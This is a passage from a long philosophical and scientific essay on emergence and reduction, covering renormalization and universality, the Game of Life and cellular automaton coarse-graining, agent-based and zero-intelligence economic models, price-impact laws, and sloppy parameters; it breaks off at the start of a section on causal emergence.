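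Philosophers who define causes by intervention say that X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. Critics objected that nobody can change an intention while holding every neuron fixed, so the test can never isolate the intention. James Woodward, in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), replied that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what an experimenter should hold fixed. He seems to be right, since nobody tests a drug by changing the dose while keeping the number of drug molecules the same. But this defense only shows that the higher level is the right place to look for some causes. The monkey's behavior could still be completely derivable from its neurons.

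### Why the details drop out

Fodor returned to Kim's challenge in 1997 and asked why there is anything except physics. He said he did not know. For some materials, physicists had already explained why very different parts can lead to the same rule. Barry Loewer took up Fodor's question in *Why is there anything except physics* (2009).

When liquid carbon dioxide warms in a sealed container, its density falls and the density of the vapor above it rises, until they become equal at 31 °C, the critical temperature. A magnet similarly loses its magnetization as it warms to a critical temperature of its own. Close to the critical temperature, the density difference and the magnetization both shrink in proportion to t^β, where t is the distance below the critical temperature as a fraction of that temperature. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim found that β was near 1/3 for eight different fluids, whereas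 van der Waals's equation gives 1/2. In 1962 Peter Heller and George Benedek measured 0.335 in manganese fluoride, a magnetic crystal. Later work puts β near 0.326 for both fluids and magnets of this type, so moving eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the density difference or the magnetization.

Physicists call this agreement universality. *Emergent Properties* compares universality to multiple realization, with the advantage that experimenters can measure how closely the different systems agree.

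In 1966 the American physicist Leo Kadanoff suggested grouping neighboring atoms into blocks and asking how the blocks affect one another. Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a general method, called renormalization, in 1971. A one-dimensional magnet is simple enough that the method can be worked through exactly.

Imagine a long row of atoms, each pointing up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). Neighbors tend to point the same way. The probability of any arrangement is proportional to e raised to the power K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + …), where K is the strength of the tendency divided by the temperature. Now leave out every second atom by adding together the probabilities of its two directions. For atom 2, the sum depends on its neighbors:

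- if atoms 1 and 3 agree, it is e^(2K) + e^(−2K), or 2 cosh 2K;
- if they disagree, it is 1 + 1 = 2.

Agreement is therefore favored by a factor of cosh 2K. If atoms 1 and 3 were direct neighbors with a coupling K′, agreement would be favored by a factor of e^(2K′). Setting the two factors equal gives

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

The thinned-out row follows the same kind of rule as the original, with a new coupling. If K starts at 1.00, it falls to 0.66, 0.35 and then 0.11 over three steps. In the original row, neighbors agree 88 percent of the time. After three steps, neighbors among the remaining atoms are eight places apart in the original row and agree only 56 percent of the time. A larger starting K takes more steps to shrink, but it still shrinks toward 0 at any temperature above absolute zero. A one-dimensional row of this kind therefore cannot be a permanent magnet.

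In a flat sheet, leaving out atoms creates new couplings between more distant ones, so physicists have to approximate. A method that Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff developed in the mid-1970s gives K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K. A coupling that starts at 0.25 falls to 0.22, 0.17 and 0.11 in successive steps, and the sheet has no overall magnetization. A coupling that starts at 0.35 rises to 0.38, 0.44 and 0.55, and the sheet becomes a magnet. The critical point is about 0.305, where the coupling stays the same at every step and the sheet looks the same at all scales. The exact value, known since 1941, is 0.441, so the approximation is crude, but it shows how a smooth formula can produce a sharp threshold.

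Very close to the threshold, each step multiplies the distance from it by about 1.68 in this approximation. Exponents such as β depend on growth factors of this kind, not on the starting coupling. Real materials also differ in many other ways, such as how strongly distant atoms affect one another, but most of these differences shrink with each step, so they don't affect the exponents. Fluids have the same exponents as magnets whose atoms can point only up or down, because a small region of space can similarly be full or nearly empty. The exponents do depend on the number of dimensions and the number of directions available. In magnets whose atoms can point any way in space, β is about 0.37.

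### Whether renormalization is a derivation from below

Robert Batterman, an American philosopher of physics, argued in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) that the explanation renormalization gives is not reductive. A physicist could in principle derive the behavior of carbon dioxide from its molecules and, separately, the behavior of manganese fluoride from its atoms, but neither derivation would explain why the exponents agree. Renormalization explains the agreement by showing that most of the lower-level detail does not affect the exponents.

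Batterman also stressed that the explanation uses an infinite system. In any finite magnet, the magnetization changes smoothly with temperature, because the formula for it contains a finite number of smooth terms. A perfectly sharp transition requires infinitely many atoms. Anderson had noticed a similar difficulty with the shape of an atomic nucleus, which can be defined exactly only for infinitely many particles. He wrote that someone who started with the laws and a computer would first have to solve an infinite problem and then apply the answer to a finite nucleus.

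The British philosopher Jeremy Butterfield replied in *Less Is Different* (2011) that behavior can be new at the higher level and still be derived from the lower one. The calculation starts from atoms and their interactions and proceeds mathematically, so it is a derivation in the ordinary sense. He also argued that describing the world does not require the infinite system, because large finite systems already show something very close to the sharp transition.

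The physics supports him. According to the theory of finite-size effects, the transition in a three-dimensional magnet L atoms across is spread over a temperature range of roughly L^(−1.6) times the critical temperature. For a crystal ten million atoms (a few millimeters) across, that is about one part in 10¹¹, far too little to measure. Treating the magnet as infinite is therefore an idealization with a known error, like the assumption behind Buys Ballot's rule. Batterman is still right that separate derivations for each substance would not explain why the substances agree. His argument shows what a good derivation has to include, but not that the rule cannot be derived. Physicists still have no strict proof for three-dimensional materials in general, and rely on approximations and simulations that agree closely with experiment.

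### Patterns and simulations

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, proposed a different test for taking a higher level seriously in *Real Patterns* (1991). He argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. His main example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. It is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

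One arrangement of five live cells, called a glider, reappears after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. To find where it will be after 1,000 steps, someone can apply the rule to every cell 1,000 times, or just move the glider 250 cells diagonally. The shortcut works unless the glider hits something. Dennett thought this shortcut was a good reason to call gliders real, even though the grid contains only cells. But the glider's motion can be derived from the cells and their rule by applying the rule four times. Dennett's argument therefore supports using higher-level descriptions, but gives no reason to think they can't be derived from the lower level.

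Dennett also let observers choose how much error to accept in exchange for a shorter description. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Nora Berenstain objects that this makes the reality of a pattern depend on people's interests. She prefers a measure based on the shortest program that reproduces the data exactly.

In 1997 the American philosopher Mark Bedau used the Game of Life to define weak emergence, in which a higher-level state can be derived from the lower level "but only by simulation". His *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002) illustrates this with another arrangement of five cells, the R pentomino, which grows wildly, throws off gliders and scatters debris across the grid. Its starting shape doesn't reveal whether the growth will ever stop, but running the game shows that it stops after 1,103 steps. By contrast, under a rule that makes every cell alive at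 the next step, the outcome is clear without a simulation.

Bedau says the definition does not depend on human limitations, because even an unlimited calculator would have to go through the same steps, only faster. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible. But the definition requires that no shortcut exist, and for the R pentomino the only evidence is that nobody has found one. One could still be found much later, just as Tucker's proof about Lorenz's equations came 36 years after the computer run.

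Bedau also describes variants of the game with simple overall behavior. If both birth and survival require exactly three live neighbors, random starting patterns soon collapse into a few small groups that are stable or blink. If both require exactly two, a changing mixture of live and dead cells spreads across the grid. People discovered both regularities by experiment and can use them to predict roughly what a new pattern will do, but they need a simulation to find out exactly which cells will be alive.

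Berenstain points out that Bedau's definition of weak emergence is too broad, because a state that looks completely random can also be obtainable only by simulation, even though it contains no pattern that anyone would want to explain. She would therefore also require the state to have a description shorter than a list of its cells, which combines Bedau's condition with Dennett's. Both conditions can hold even if the cells and their rule fix everything that happens and a long enough simulation can derive every outcome from the lower level.

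The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the word "emergence" in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He objected to people calling intelligence "emergent" as if that explained it, though he accepted saying that one thing arises from another if a specific account of how it does so follows. He suggested deleting the word, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether the sentence predicts anything different. For example, "Intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" makes the same predictions as "intelligence is a product of neurons firing".

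The objection is correct about that use of the word, but it does not affect the arguments from universality, since renormalization predicts that particular fluids and magnets will have the same exponents. The objection applies only partly to Bedau. The claim that the R pentomino is weakly emergent could be refuted if someone discovered a formula for when its growth stops. But even if the claim is right, it does not explain why the growth stops at step 1,103 instead of continuing forever.

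## Economies built from simulated agents (1962–2026)

In 1962, the American economist Gary Becker showed that at least one economy-wide rule, the law of demand, can be explained with almost no account of how individuals choose. Under this law, people in total buy less of a good when its price rises. Economists who later followed Lucas in wanting microfoundations still assumed that they would need a good account of individual choice.

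Becker imagined households that choose at random. Suppose each has 100 to spend on bread at 1 a loaf and milk at 1 a pint, and is equally likely to pick any combination that uses up the money. The average across many households is 50 loaves and 50 pints. If bread goes up to 2, nobody can buy more than 50 loaves, and the average falls to 25. Part of that fall occurs because the households have become poorer, so Becker also considered giving them enough extra money to afford the old average, which takes 150 in all. The most anyone can buy is then 75 loaves. The average is 37.5, still below 50, and because the households choose at random, this fall comes entirely from the limit on spending.

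Peck (2004) describes a second kind of irrational household in Becker's paper, one that tries to keep buying what it bought before. With 150 to spend, a household that used to buy little bread can keep doing so, but one that bought more than 75 loaves has to cut back.

The economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker had not got rid of rationality. According to Langlois (2009) in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Kirzner objected that Becker's households take prices as given. Somebody has to change the prices, and Kirzner thought this required people who notice that a different offer would serve them better. Becker had written that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) accepts this for the slope of demand, but warns against reading it as a claim that such markets are efficient.

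### Traders who bid at random

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published simulations that bear on both points, because their random traders set the prices themselves. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asks, and a trade takes place whenever a bid and an ask cross. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder 2022) describes the market Gode and Sunder started with, a classroom exercise at Carnegie Mellon University with six buyers and six sellers. Each seller had a private list of costs (one paid $34 for the first unit and $46 for the second), and each buyer had a private list of values. Supply and demand crossed between $82 and $86, which none of the traders knew. When students traded by keyboard, prices quickly settled in the low $80s.

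Gode and Sunder then replaced the students with twelve copies of a one-line program. A seller asked a random price between her cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and his value. The program had no memory and could not learn. Prices varied more than they had with the students but ended up near the predicted range. The market also captured about 99 percent of the largest possible total gain from trade, the same as with the students, so Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for it.

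A market loses potential gains when a buyer who values a good less gets it instead of one who values it more. A buyer with a value of 60 cannot bid above 60, so she seldom beats a buyer with a value of 120. She beats a buyer with a value of 65 more often, but the loss is then only 5. Sunder reports a mathematical version with one buyer and one seller who should trade and an unlimited number of others who should not. Even then, expected efficiency never drops below about 80 percent.

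The claim about prices has held up less well. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders can miss the equilibrium price by a wide margin when supply and demand are asymmetric. In a simplified case, every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer has a value of 150, and sellers outnumber buyers. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to 50. But random bids and asks can produce trades at any price from 50 to 150, and if a computer pairs traders one at a time, the average price is 100. Cliff and Bruten could predict the size of the error from probabilities alone, and they got much closer to human prices by letting the traders learn a little.

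Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that the prices converge. In 150 simulated trading periods with random traders, the median standard deviation of prices was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for human traders. They also reject Gode and Sunder's description of the ban on losses as a budget constraint imposed by the market. A buyer may have more cash than the good is worth to her, and no auctioneer could tell, so if she refuses to overpay, that is her own behavior. They are right about this, and when Gode and Sunder removed the ban, the high efficiency disappeared. But refusing to lose money is a much weaker requirement than choosing the most profitable offer, and in the double auction it was enough for efficiency, though not for steady prices.

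Data from real exchanges offer some support. In *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko assumed that orders arrive at random and derived a formula for how the gap between the best bid and the best ask depends on the arrival rate. The formula accounted for 96 percent of the variation in that gap across eleven stocks on the London Stock Exchange. They took the arrival rates from the data, so traders' reasons for placing orders may still affect those rates.

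### Kirman's case against the representative individual

Macroeconomists looking for microfoundations mostly gave the whole economy the preferences of one rational household instead, which avoided the problem raised by the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, wrote that this representative agent "deserves a decent burial". His first objection was the theorem itself. He and Karl-Josef Koch had proved in 1986 that it holds even if everyone has identical preferences and nearly the same income.

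Even if a representative agent fits past data, a new policy may affect people differently and so change which agent would represent them. Kirman cites a stock market model in which a rule limiting purchases on credit binds only some investors, so a representative agent built before the rule wrongly predicts its effects.

The representative's preferences can also be a wrong guide to what is good for people. In 1984, Michael Jerison constructed an example in which the representative prefers the first of two situations, while both of the consumers it represents prefer the second. The representative's purchases match the pair's combined purchases, but those totals don't show who gets what.

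Kirman's last objection is that testing a theory by modeling the economy as a single household also tests the assumption that one household can represent everyone, so if the data don't fit, either could be wrong. For example, American consumption is smoother than one forward-looking household's spending should be, given how incomes move, and economists took this as evidence against the theory of forward-looking saving. Richard Clarida showed that a population of people of different ages, each following the theory, produces the smoother path.

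Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, found that people's preferences must meet very restrictive conditions before a single agent with preferences of the same structure can represent them. In 1998, however, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith simulated an economy of many households that could not insure themselves against losing their jobs, and found that average wealth alone predicted the next period's average almost perfectly. The forecast barely depended on how wealth was distributed, because most of it belonged to households that saved nearly the same share of an extra dollar, as Gorman's condition requires. Poor households behaved differently but owned too little to affect the average much. They matter more for questions about spending, and many macroeconomists now use models that include the whole distribution of households.

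### How an agent-based model works

Kirman wanted economists to study how different people interact directly. In an agent-based model, a program gives each simulated person or firm its own state and its own rule of behavior, lets them act on one another, and adds up the results. The American economist Thomas Schelling published an early example in 1971, which he had worked out with coins on a board. In a common computer version it goes like this:

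1. Scatter equal numbers of two kinds of agent over a grid at random, leaving some squares empty.
2. For each agent, look at the eight surrounding squares and work out what share of its neighbors are of its own kind.
3. If the share is below a threshold, say 30 percent, move the agent to an empty square.
4. Repeat until every agent is content, then compute the average share of like neighbors.

The average share of like neighbors starts near 50 percent, well above what any agent demands, and typically ends around 70. When an agent moves out, its former neighbors of the same kind each have one fewer like neighbor, which may push one of them below the threshold. Its arrival elsewhere can do the same to agents of the other kind. The moves stop once the agents have formed clusters, because clusters are stable.

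Schelling's model shows that a city can be segregated even if its residents don't want segregation. It can't show how any actual city became segregated. In the United States, property deeds and mortgage lenders kept Black families out of many neighborhoods, whatever share of same-race neighbors the residents wanted.

### A model of Austria

Going from coins to a national economy mostly requires data. According to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), Barbara Bergmann made the first attempt in 1974. Her model had workers, firms, a bank, a government and a central bank, and it could fit American statistics from 1967 to 1970. The most influential recent model, which Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published in 2023, represents Austria with one simulated agent for each real person and firm.

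Each simulated quarter, the firms forecast growth and inflation by extending recent trends. They then set prices and production, hire workers, borrow, and buy materials. Households spend out of their incomes, and the central bank adjusts its interest rate by a formula. The program adds up everyone's output to get gross domestic product (GDP), and the modelers average many runs.

Poledna's group compared the model's forecasts, for quarters not used in setting it up, with those of two standard models. One was purely statistical and extrapolated several economic series together. The other was of the kind that grew out of Lucas's program, with forward-looking households and firms. The agent-based forecasts were about as good, which was a modest success, but earlier agent-based models had seldom been tested this way. The Bank of Canada has since built a version for the Canadian economy to support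 its projections, and economists at the Bank of Italy released a fast open-source version, *BeforeIT.jl* (2025).

It is less clear why the forecasts work. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) covers 38 countries and reports smaller errors than the Austrian model after changes to the agents' rules, the data and the fitting method. None of the models it compares predicted Austrian investment well from 2015 to 2018. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) attributes the accuracy mainly to the input-output table, a record of how much each industry buys from every other. Its model starts from the same kind of table, but its simulated firms start up, compete and close by entirely different rules. It forecasts Austrian output about as well with roughly 1/183,000 of the computing steps.

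That comparison is only weak evidence. Two models that differ in nearly everything can have similar errors for different reasons, and in calm years simple extrapolation also forecasts output fairly well. A better test would change only the agents' rules and keep the model and table the same.

### Firm sizes

Some economy-wide regularities are much more exact than a GDP forecast. In 2001 the American modeler Robert Axtell used 1997 Census data on all of the roughly 5.5 million American firms with employees. He found that the share of firms with more than s employees is proportional to s^(−1.059), so the number of firms above a given size falls by a factor of about 11 when that size increases tenfold. When the exponent is exactly −1, the pattern is called Zipf's law, after a linguist who found it in word frequencies.

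One derivation uses almost no economics. Suppose that each year a firm's size is multiplied by a random factor g, which does not depend on how big the firm is. A firm will have more than s employees next year if it has more than s/g now. If G(s) is the share of firms above size s, a distribution that stays the same from year to year must satisfy

G(s) = ⟨G(s/g)⟩,

where the average is over g. Substituting G(s) = Cs^(−α) gives ⟨g^α⟩ = 1. If firms on average neither grow nor shrink, then ⟨g⟩ = 1, so α = 1. The argument also needs a minimum size that keeps firms from dwindling to nothing, and this raises α slightly above 1.

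Lucas had proposed another explanation in 1978, that better managers run larger firms, but it gives this distribution only if one assumes a suitable distribution of talent. Axtell later built a model with 120 million simulated workers who form teams and share the output equally. Productive teams attract workers, but as a team grows, its members have less reason to work hard, and the best ones leave. The model also produces roughly the right firm sizes.

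We can't choose among these accounts from the size distribution alone, but other data can rule some versions out. In 1996 Michael Stanley and colleagues found that growth rates vary less among large American companies than among small ones. Among companies a thousand times larger, the spread is about a third as wide, so g does depend on size. The rule itself is also in doubt, because Illenin Kondo, Logan Lewis and Andrea Stella reported in 2023 that other heavy-tailed distributions fit confidential Census records better than Zipf's law does, even among the largest firms.

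### The square-root law of price impact

An investor who buys a large block of shares pushes the price up. Traders have found that the average rise, I, grows roughly as the square root of the amount bought:

I/σ = c (Q/V)^δ, with δ ≈ ½.

Q is the size of the order, V is the stock's daily trading volume, σ is its typical daily price change, and c is a constant near 1. If σ is 2 percent, buying 1 percent of a day's volume raises the price by about 0.2 percent, and buying four times as much only doubles the effect.

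Investors split large orders into many small ones, and ordinary market records do not show which small orders belong together. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) used eight years of records covering every account that traded liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The average δ was 0.489 across 2,299 stock-level measurements and 0.493 across 1,293 individual traders.

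These data are evidence against two derivations. Xavier Gabaix and colleagues had argued that δ = β − 1, where β describes how quickly very large orders become rare. They assumed that the sizes of investing companies follow Zipf's law. J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues had derived δ = α − 1, where α describes how quickly orders split into very many pieces become rare. Both formulas give δ = ½ for an exponent of 1.5, but they also give δ = 0.8 for a stock with an exponent of 1.8. Sato and Kanazawa found no such relation.

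They favor a third derivation, based on the offers waiting above the current price. Few sellers remain just above that price, because nearby offers have already found buyers. Suppose the number of shares on offer at a distance x above the price is kx. An investor who buys everything up to a rise of I gets

Q = ½kI², so I = √(2Q/k).

If the number on offer instead grew as x^γ, δ would be 1/(1 + γ). Most of the offers in the theory are ones that people would make but have not yet submitted, so k is hard to measure.

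Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law*, tested all three formulas in a simulated market calibrated to Tokyo data. They concluded that the law requires both that investors split their orders and that other traders keep supplying new offers. Researchers can prevent order splitting in a simulation, which they can't do on a real exchange, but the results show only what is necessary in that model.

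### When many rules give the same totals

Joshua Epstein, an American who built some of the best-known agent-based models, argued in 1999 that nobody has explained a social pattern without growing it from simulated individual agents. He added that this is not enough, since different rules may grow the same pattern. For example, Becker's random households buy, on average, exactly what a rational household would buy if it always spent half its income on each good, so nobody could distinguish the two populations using only a record of total purchases, however long.

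Defenders of agent-based models can reply that this is a discovery. If random and rational shoppers produce the same demand, an economist can predict total demand without knowing which kind people are, just as a physicist can find a fluid's critical exponents without knowing the details of its molecules. The reply holds for Becker's result, because the algebra shows why the choice rule doesn't affect it. It is weaker where modelers have only tried a few rules and got similar totals, because economists have no counterpart to renormalization that would show which differences between agents can be ignored.

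The details may also matter for other questions. Individual records would be enough to identify the random shoppers immediately, because the same household would buy 90 loaves one week and 5 the next. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used this approach to compare people's actual choices with Becker's random ones. Rules that produce the same past totals can also give different predictions for a new policy, which is the case where Lucas wanted microfoundations.

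### Hoover and Epstein on the lower level

Kevin Hoover, an American economist and philosopher, argued in *The Methodology of Empirical Macroeconomics* (2001) that complete microfoundations are out of reach and that macroeconomics does not need them. He accepts supervenience but notes that nobody could write down and solve the equations for every person in a country, and he regards the representative individual as really an economy-wide total. He also points out that individuals have to think about the whole economy. A firm deciding whether to borrow needs a forecast of inflation, so the theory of the firm already contains a higher-level quantity. Central banks also affect inflation by changing interest rates, which is good evidence that economy-wide quantities are real causes.

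The Austrian model counters part of Hoover's argument. Its firms forecast inflation, yet inflation in the model is only an average of the prices the firms set. So people can react to an aggregate that is nothing more than the sum of what they do. Hoover's practical point still holds, because the modelers chose the forecasting rule and estimated it from economy-wide data rather than deriving it from anyone's preferences.

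In a 2014 article and in *The Ant Trap* (2015), the American philosopher Brian Epstein rejected the premise, shared by Hoover and his opponents, that facts about individuals determine the economic facts. If the freezers of a large coffee chain fail overnight and the stock spoils, the company may become insolvent while its owners, employees and customers are asleep, with nothing about any of them having changed. So two economies could be alike in every fact about individuals and still differ in how many firms are insolvent.

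The obvious reply is to add freezers, stock and buildings to the lower level, as microeconomists already do when they list a firm's equipment and as every agent-based model that tracks inventories does. Epstein answers that the additions have no natural stopping point, because whether the company owes a debt may depend on a statute, or on how a court read a similar contract decades ago. His argument is convincing against the claim that an economy is nothing but people and their choices. However, the economy could still supervene on a lower level that includes objects, laws and past events, and the argument does not settle how much of that detail an economist would need to derive a rule.

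## Tests for whether a higher-level description stands on its own (1985–2026)

For a very small system, anyone can work out exactly how much lower-level detail is needed, though it is hard to say how much an economist needs. One such system has three states, A, B1 and B2, and moves at random in steps. From A it always goes to B1 or B2, with equal probability, and it stays there until it returns to A. An observer wants to merge B1 and B2 into a single state, B, and still predict as well as someone who can tell them apart.

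Suppose the system returns to A with probability 0.2 at each step, whether it is in B1 or B2. The merged description is then closed. Someone who knows only that the system is in B can forecast a return to A as accurately as someone who knows which of the two states it is in.

Now suppose the probability of returning to A is 0.1 from B1 and 0.5 from B2. When the system has just left A, its chance of returning at the next step is the average of the two, 0.3. If it is still in B a step later, it is more likely to be in B1, because it would have been more likely to return to A from B2. The chance of a return is then 0.24, and it falls to 0.12 if the system is still in B after five steps. The observer can therefore improve the forecast by counting the steps since the last visit to A, and improve it further by learning whether the state is B1 or B2.

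John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the general condition in their 1960 textbook on such chains. Merging states into groups loses nothing if, for any two groups, every state in the first has the same probability of moving to the second. A grouping that fails this test may still be good enough for some questions. In the second case, the system spends one step in seven at A in the long run. A merged chain that returns from B with a fixed probability of 1/6 gives the same figure, although it gets the timing of the returns wrong. Similarly, climate modelers can predict averages without predicting particular storms.

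### Wolfram's irreducible systems

An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without following it through every day in between. In 1985 Stephen Wolfram argued that such shortcuts may be the exception in physics. A predictor can take a shortcut only if it can perform more powerful computations than the system it predicts. But some very simple systems can carry out any computation that a computer can, and Wolfram argued that no predictor can systematically take shortcuts with those. He called them computationally irreducible and thought they were common in nature. If so, physicists would often have to simulate a system step by step to find out what it does.

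Wolfram's main examples were elementary cellular automata, simpler relatives of the Game of Life that consist of a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can have eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under some rules, every row settles down or repeats. Others produce patterns that look random, or moving structures that collide in complicated ways. Wolfram conjectured that most rules of these last two kinds are irreducible.

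Israeli and Goldenfeld pointed out in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that physicists rarely want to know every detail. They tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. For each rule, they divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a way to replace each block with a single symbol, along with a new rule for the symbols. Running the original rule for N steps and then replacing the blocks always had to give the same row as replacing the blocks first and then running the new rule for one step.

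Rule 146 passes, although its patterns look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if its neighborhood is 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and wrote 1 for a full block, meaning three 1s, and 0 for any other block. Three steps of rule 146 then change the grouped row exactly as one step of rule 128 would. Under rule 128, a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbors are also 1. The two rules match because three 1s in a row under rule 146 can come only from five in a row one step earlier, and therefore from nine in a row three steps earlier. For a full block, those nine cells are the block itself and its two neighbors. Changing cells in a block that is not full can alter the detailed pattern indefinitely, but the grouped pattern stays the same as long as the block doesn't become full.

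They found groupings for 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether the other 16 have groupings that their computers could not reach. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a faster method to search for every grouping that turns one elementary rule into another, with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new groupings but none for those 16 rules, and nobody has proved whether any exist.

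The count of 240 overstates how much people can predict. Rule 110 can run any computer program, so it is irreducible, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld found a very simple grouping for it. The pattern 01010 can be present at the start but never appears afterwards. If 1 stands for that block and 0 for every other block, the grouped row is all 0s from the first step on. This prediction is correct but gives almost no information about what the program does. Many of Song and Grochow's new groupings also lead to a row that never changes.

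Israeli and Goldenfeld give a better example in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They took an automaton with 14 possible values per cell, which Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had designed to imitate any other cellular automaton, and filled in the parts of its rule that the designers had left open. They could then reduce it to an automaton with four possible values per cell, in which the cells never change. The reduced version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else. So a system can be irreducible in its details and still have a higher-level rule that is easy to use, though that rule may not describe the quantity a scientist cares about.

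Groupings are much more common than chance would suggest. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have one. A two-cell block can take four values, so Israeli and Goldenfeld also picked rules at random from all those with four values per cell, and only about one in 16 million had a grouping. They explained the difference by the amount of information in a rule. The table for large blocks is enormous, but it follows entirely from the eight entries of the original rule, so it must be full of regularities. They conjectured that nearly every automaton has a grouping at a large enough scale. Their simulations support this, but they have no proof, and much of the evidence comes from patterns that never appear, as with rule 110.

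### A magnetization that no general method can calculate

In an irreducible system, a long enough simulation will still give the state at any chosen step. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) described magnets with properties that no calculation, however long, is guaranteed to determine. They imagined an infinite sheet of atoms, each in state 0 or 1, with the same pattern of interactions repeated across it. They chose the interactions so that when the sheet has its lowest energy, successive strips of atoms record successive steps of a cellular automaton. A magnetic field along one edge sets the automaton's starting state. If the automaton can run any computer program, the sheet contains the program's entire run.

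They then added blocks of atoms that become all 0s or all 1s depending on the value of a cell. With large enough blocks, the magnetization of the sheet (the share of atoms in state 1) depends on what the program eventually does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A general method for calculating the magnetization of these sheets would answer such questions, so it cannot exist either. The same argument applies to the correlations between distant atoms and most other averages that physicists measure.

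The theorem by Gu and colleagues shows that no single method can calculate the magnetization of every sheet. It also implies that for at least one particular sheet, nobody can prove the answer from a given set of axioms, which is probably the closest anyone has come to a mathematical example of strong emergence. The interactions and the field still determine the magnetization, so supervenience holds, and physicists can calculate it exactly for many other sheets. The theorem is therefore narrower than Gu and colleagues' conclusion that Anderson was right and that some macroscopic laws cannot be deduced from the parts.

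The result depends on the sheet being infinite. For a sheet with only a million strips, running the automaton for a million steps and counting the 1s gives the answer. Physicists can safely treat an ordinary large magnet as infinite because they can calculate how small the error is. But no general method exists for calculating how large one of Gu and colleagues' sheets must be before its magnetization settles near the infinite value, because such a method would provide the one that Turing's proof rules out. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to any real piece of material.

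### Stiff and sloppy parameters

A more ordinary obstacle to derivation is that the lower-level laws contain numbers nobody has measured. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) found in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* that this often matters little, because higher-level predictions depend on only a few combinations of those numbers.

Their simplest model has particles on a line of sites. At each step, a particle stays where it is or moves up to three sites left or right, and each of these seven options has its own probability. After one step, an experimenter can work out all seven probabilities from the positions of the particles. After many steps, only three combinations of them are still easy to measure: the rate at which the number of particles grows or shrinks (if the probabilities do not add up to one), the particles' average drift, and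 how fast they spread out.

For example, suppose particles of one kind move one site left or right at every step, with equal probability. Particles of another kind stay put three-quarters of the time and otherwise move two sites, left or right with equal probability. After one step, a particle's position shows which kind it is. But both kinds have no drift and the same average squared movement per step, and after 100 steps roughly 3.5 percent of either kind are more than 20 sites from where they started. An engineer who wants to know how far a pollutant will spread after many steps does not need to know which kind of particle it is made of.

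Machta and colleagues measured the importance of each combination of parameters with a table of numbers called the Fisher information matrix, g. If the parameters change by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the sum of gᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs shows how easily someone could detect the change from the model's output. Combinations whose changes are easy to detect are called stiff, and the rest are called sloppy. The group also studied a sheet of 64 × 64 magnetic atoms at its critical temperature, described by 13 parameters. As they recorded fewer of the atoms, changes in only two combinations remained easy to detect. These were the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the applied field, the same two that renormalization picks out.

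This method identifies constants that can be ignored, whereas the closure test identifies which states can be merged. *Invariance before structure* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of compression, and a system may allow one without the other. Researchers can look for the first kind even in models that are too complicated for renormalization. Machta and colleagues show the same ordering from stiff to sloppy in a model of signaling inside cells, where measuring the sloppiest combinations of constants would take billions of times more data than measuring the stiffest. In 2021 Karl Naumann-Woleske and colleagues found a few stiff combinations in several models of whole economies, including an agent-based one.

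This partly shows economists which details they can leave out. But the method compares only versions of one model with slightly different constants, so it cannot show whether the agents' rules are right. Whether a parameter is sloppy also depends on what one measures. For example, the probability of a two-site move is stiff if one measures after one step, but sloppy after 100. Lucas's objection therefore still applies, because a detail that made no difference in past data can matter under a new policy.

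### Hoel's causal emergence

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, made the stronger claim that a higher-level description can contain more causal information than the complete lower-level one. They called this causal emergence. It would be surprising if true, because coarse-graining only removes information.

They used a measure called effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and records the next state. The uncertainty about a state, in bits, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the p's are the probabilities of the possibilities. Effective information is

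H(next state) − average H(next state, given the state that was set).

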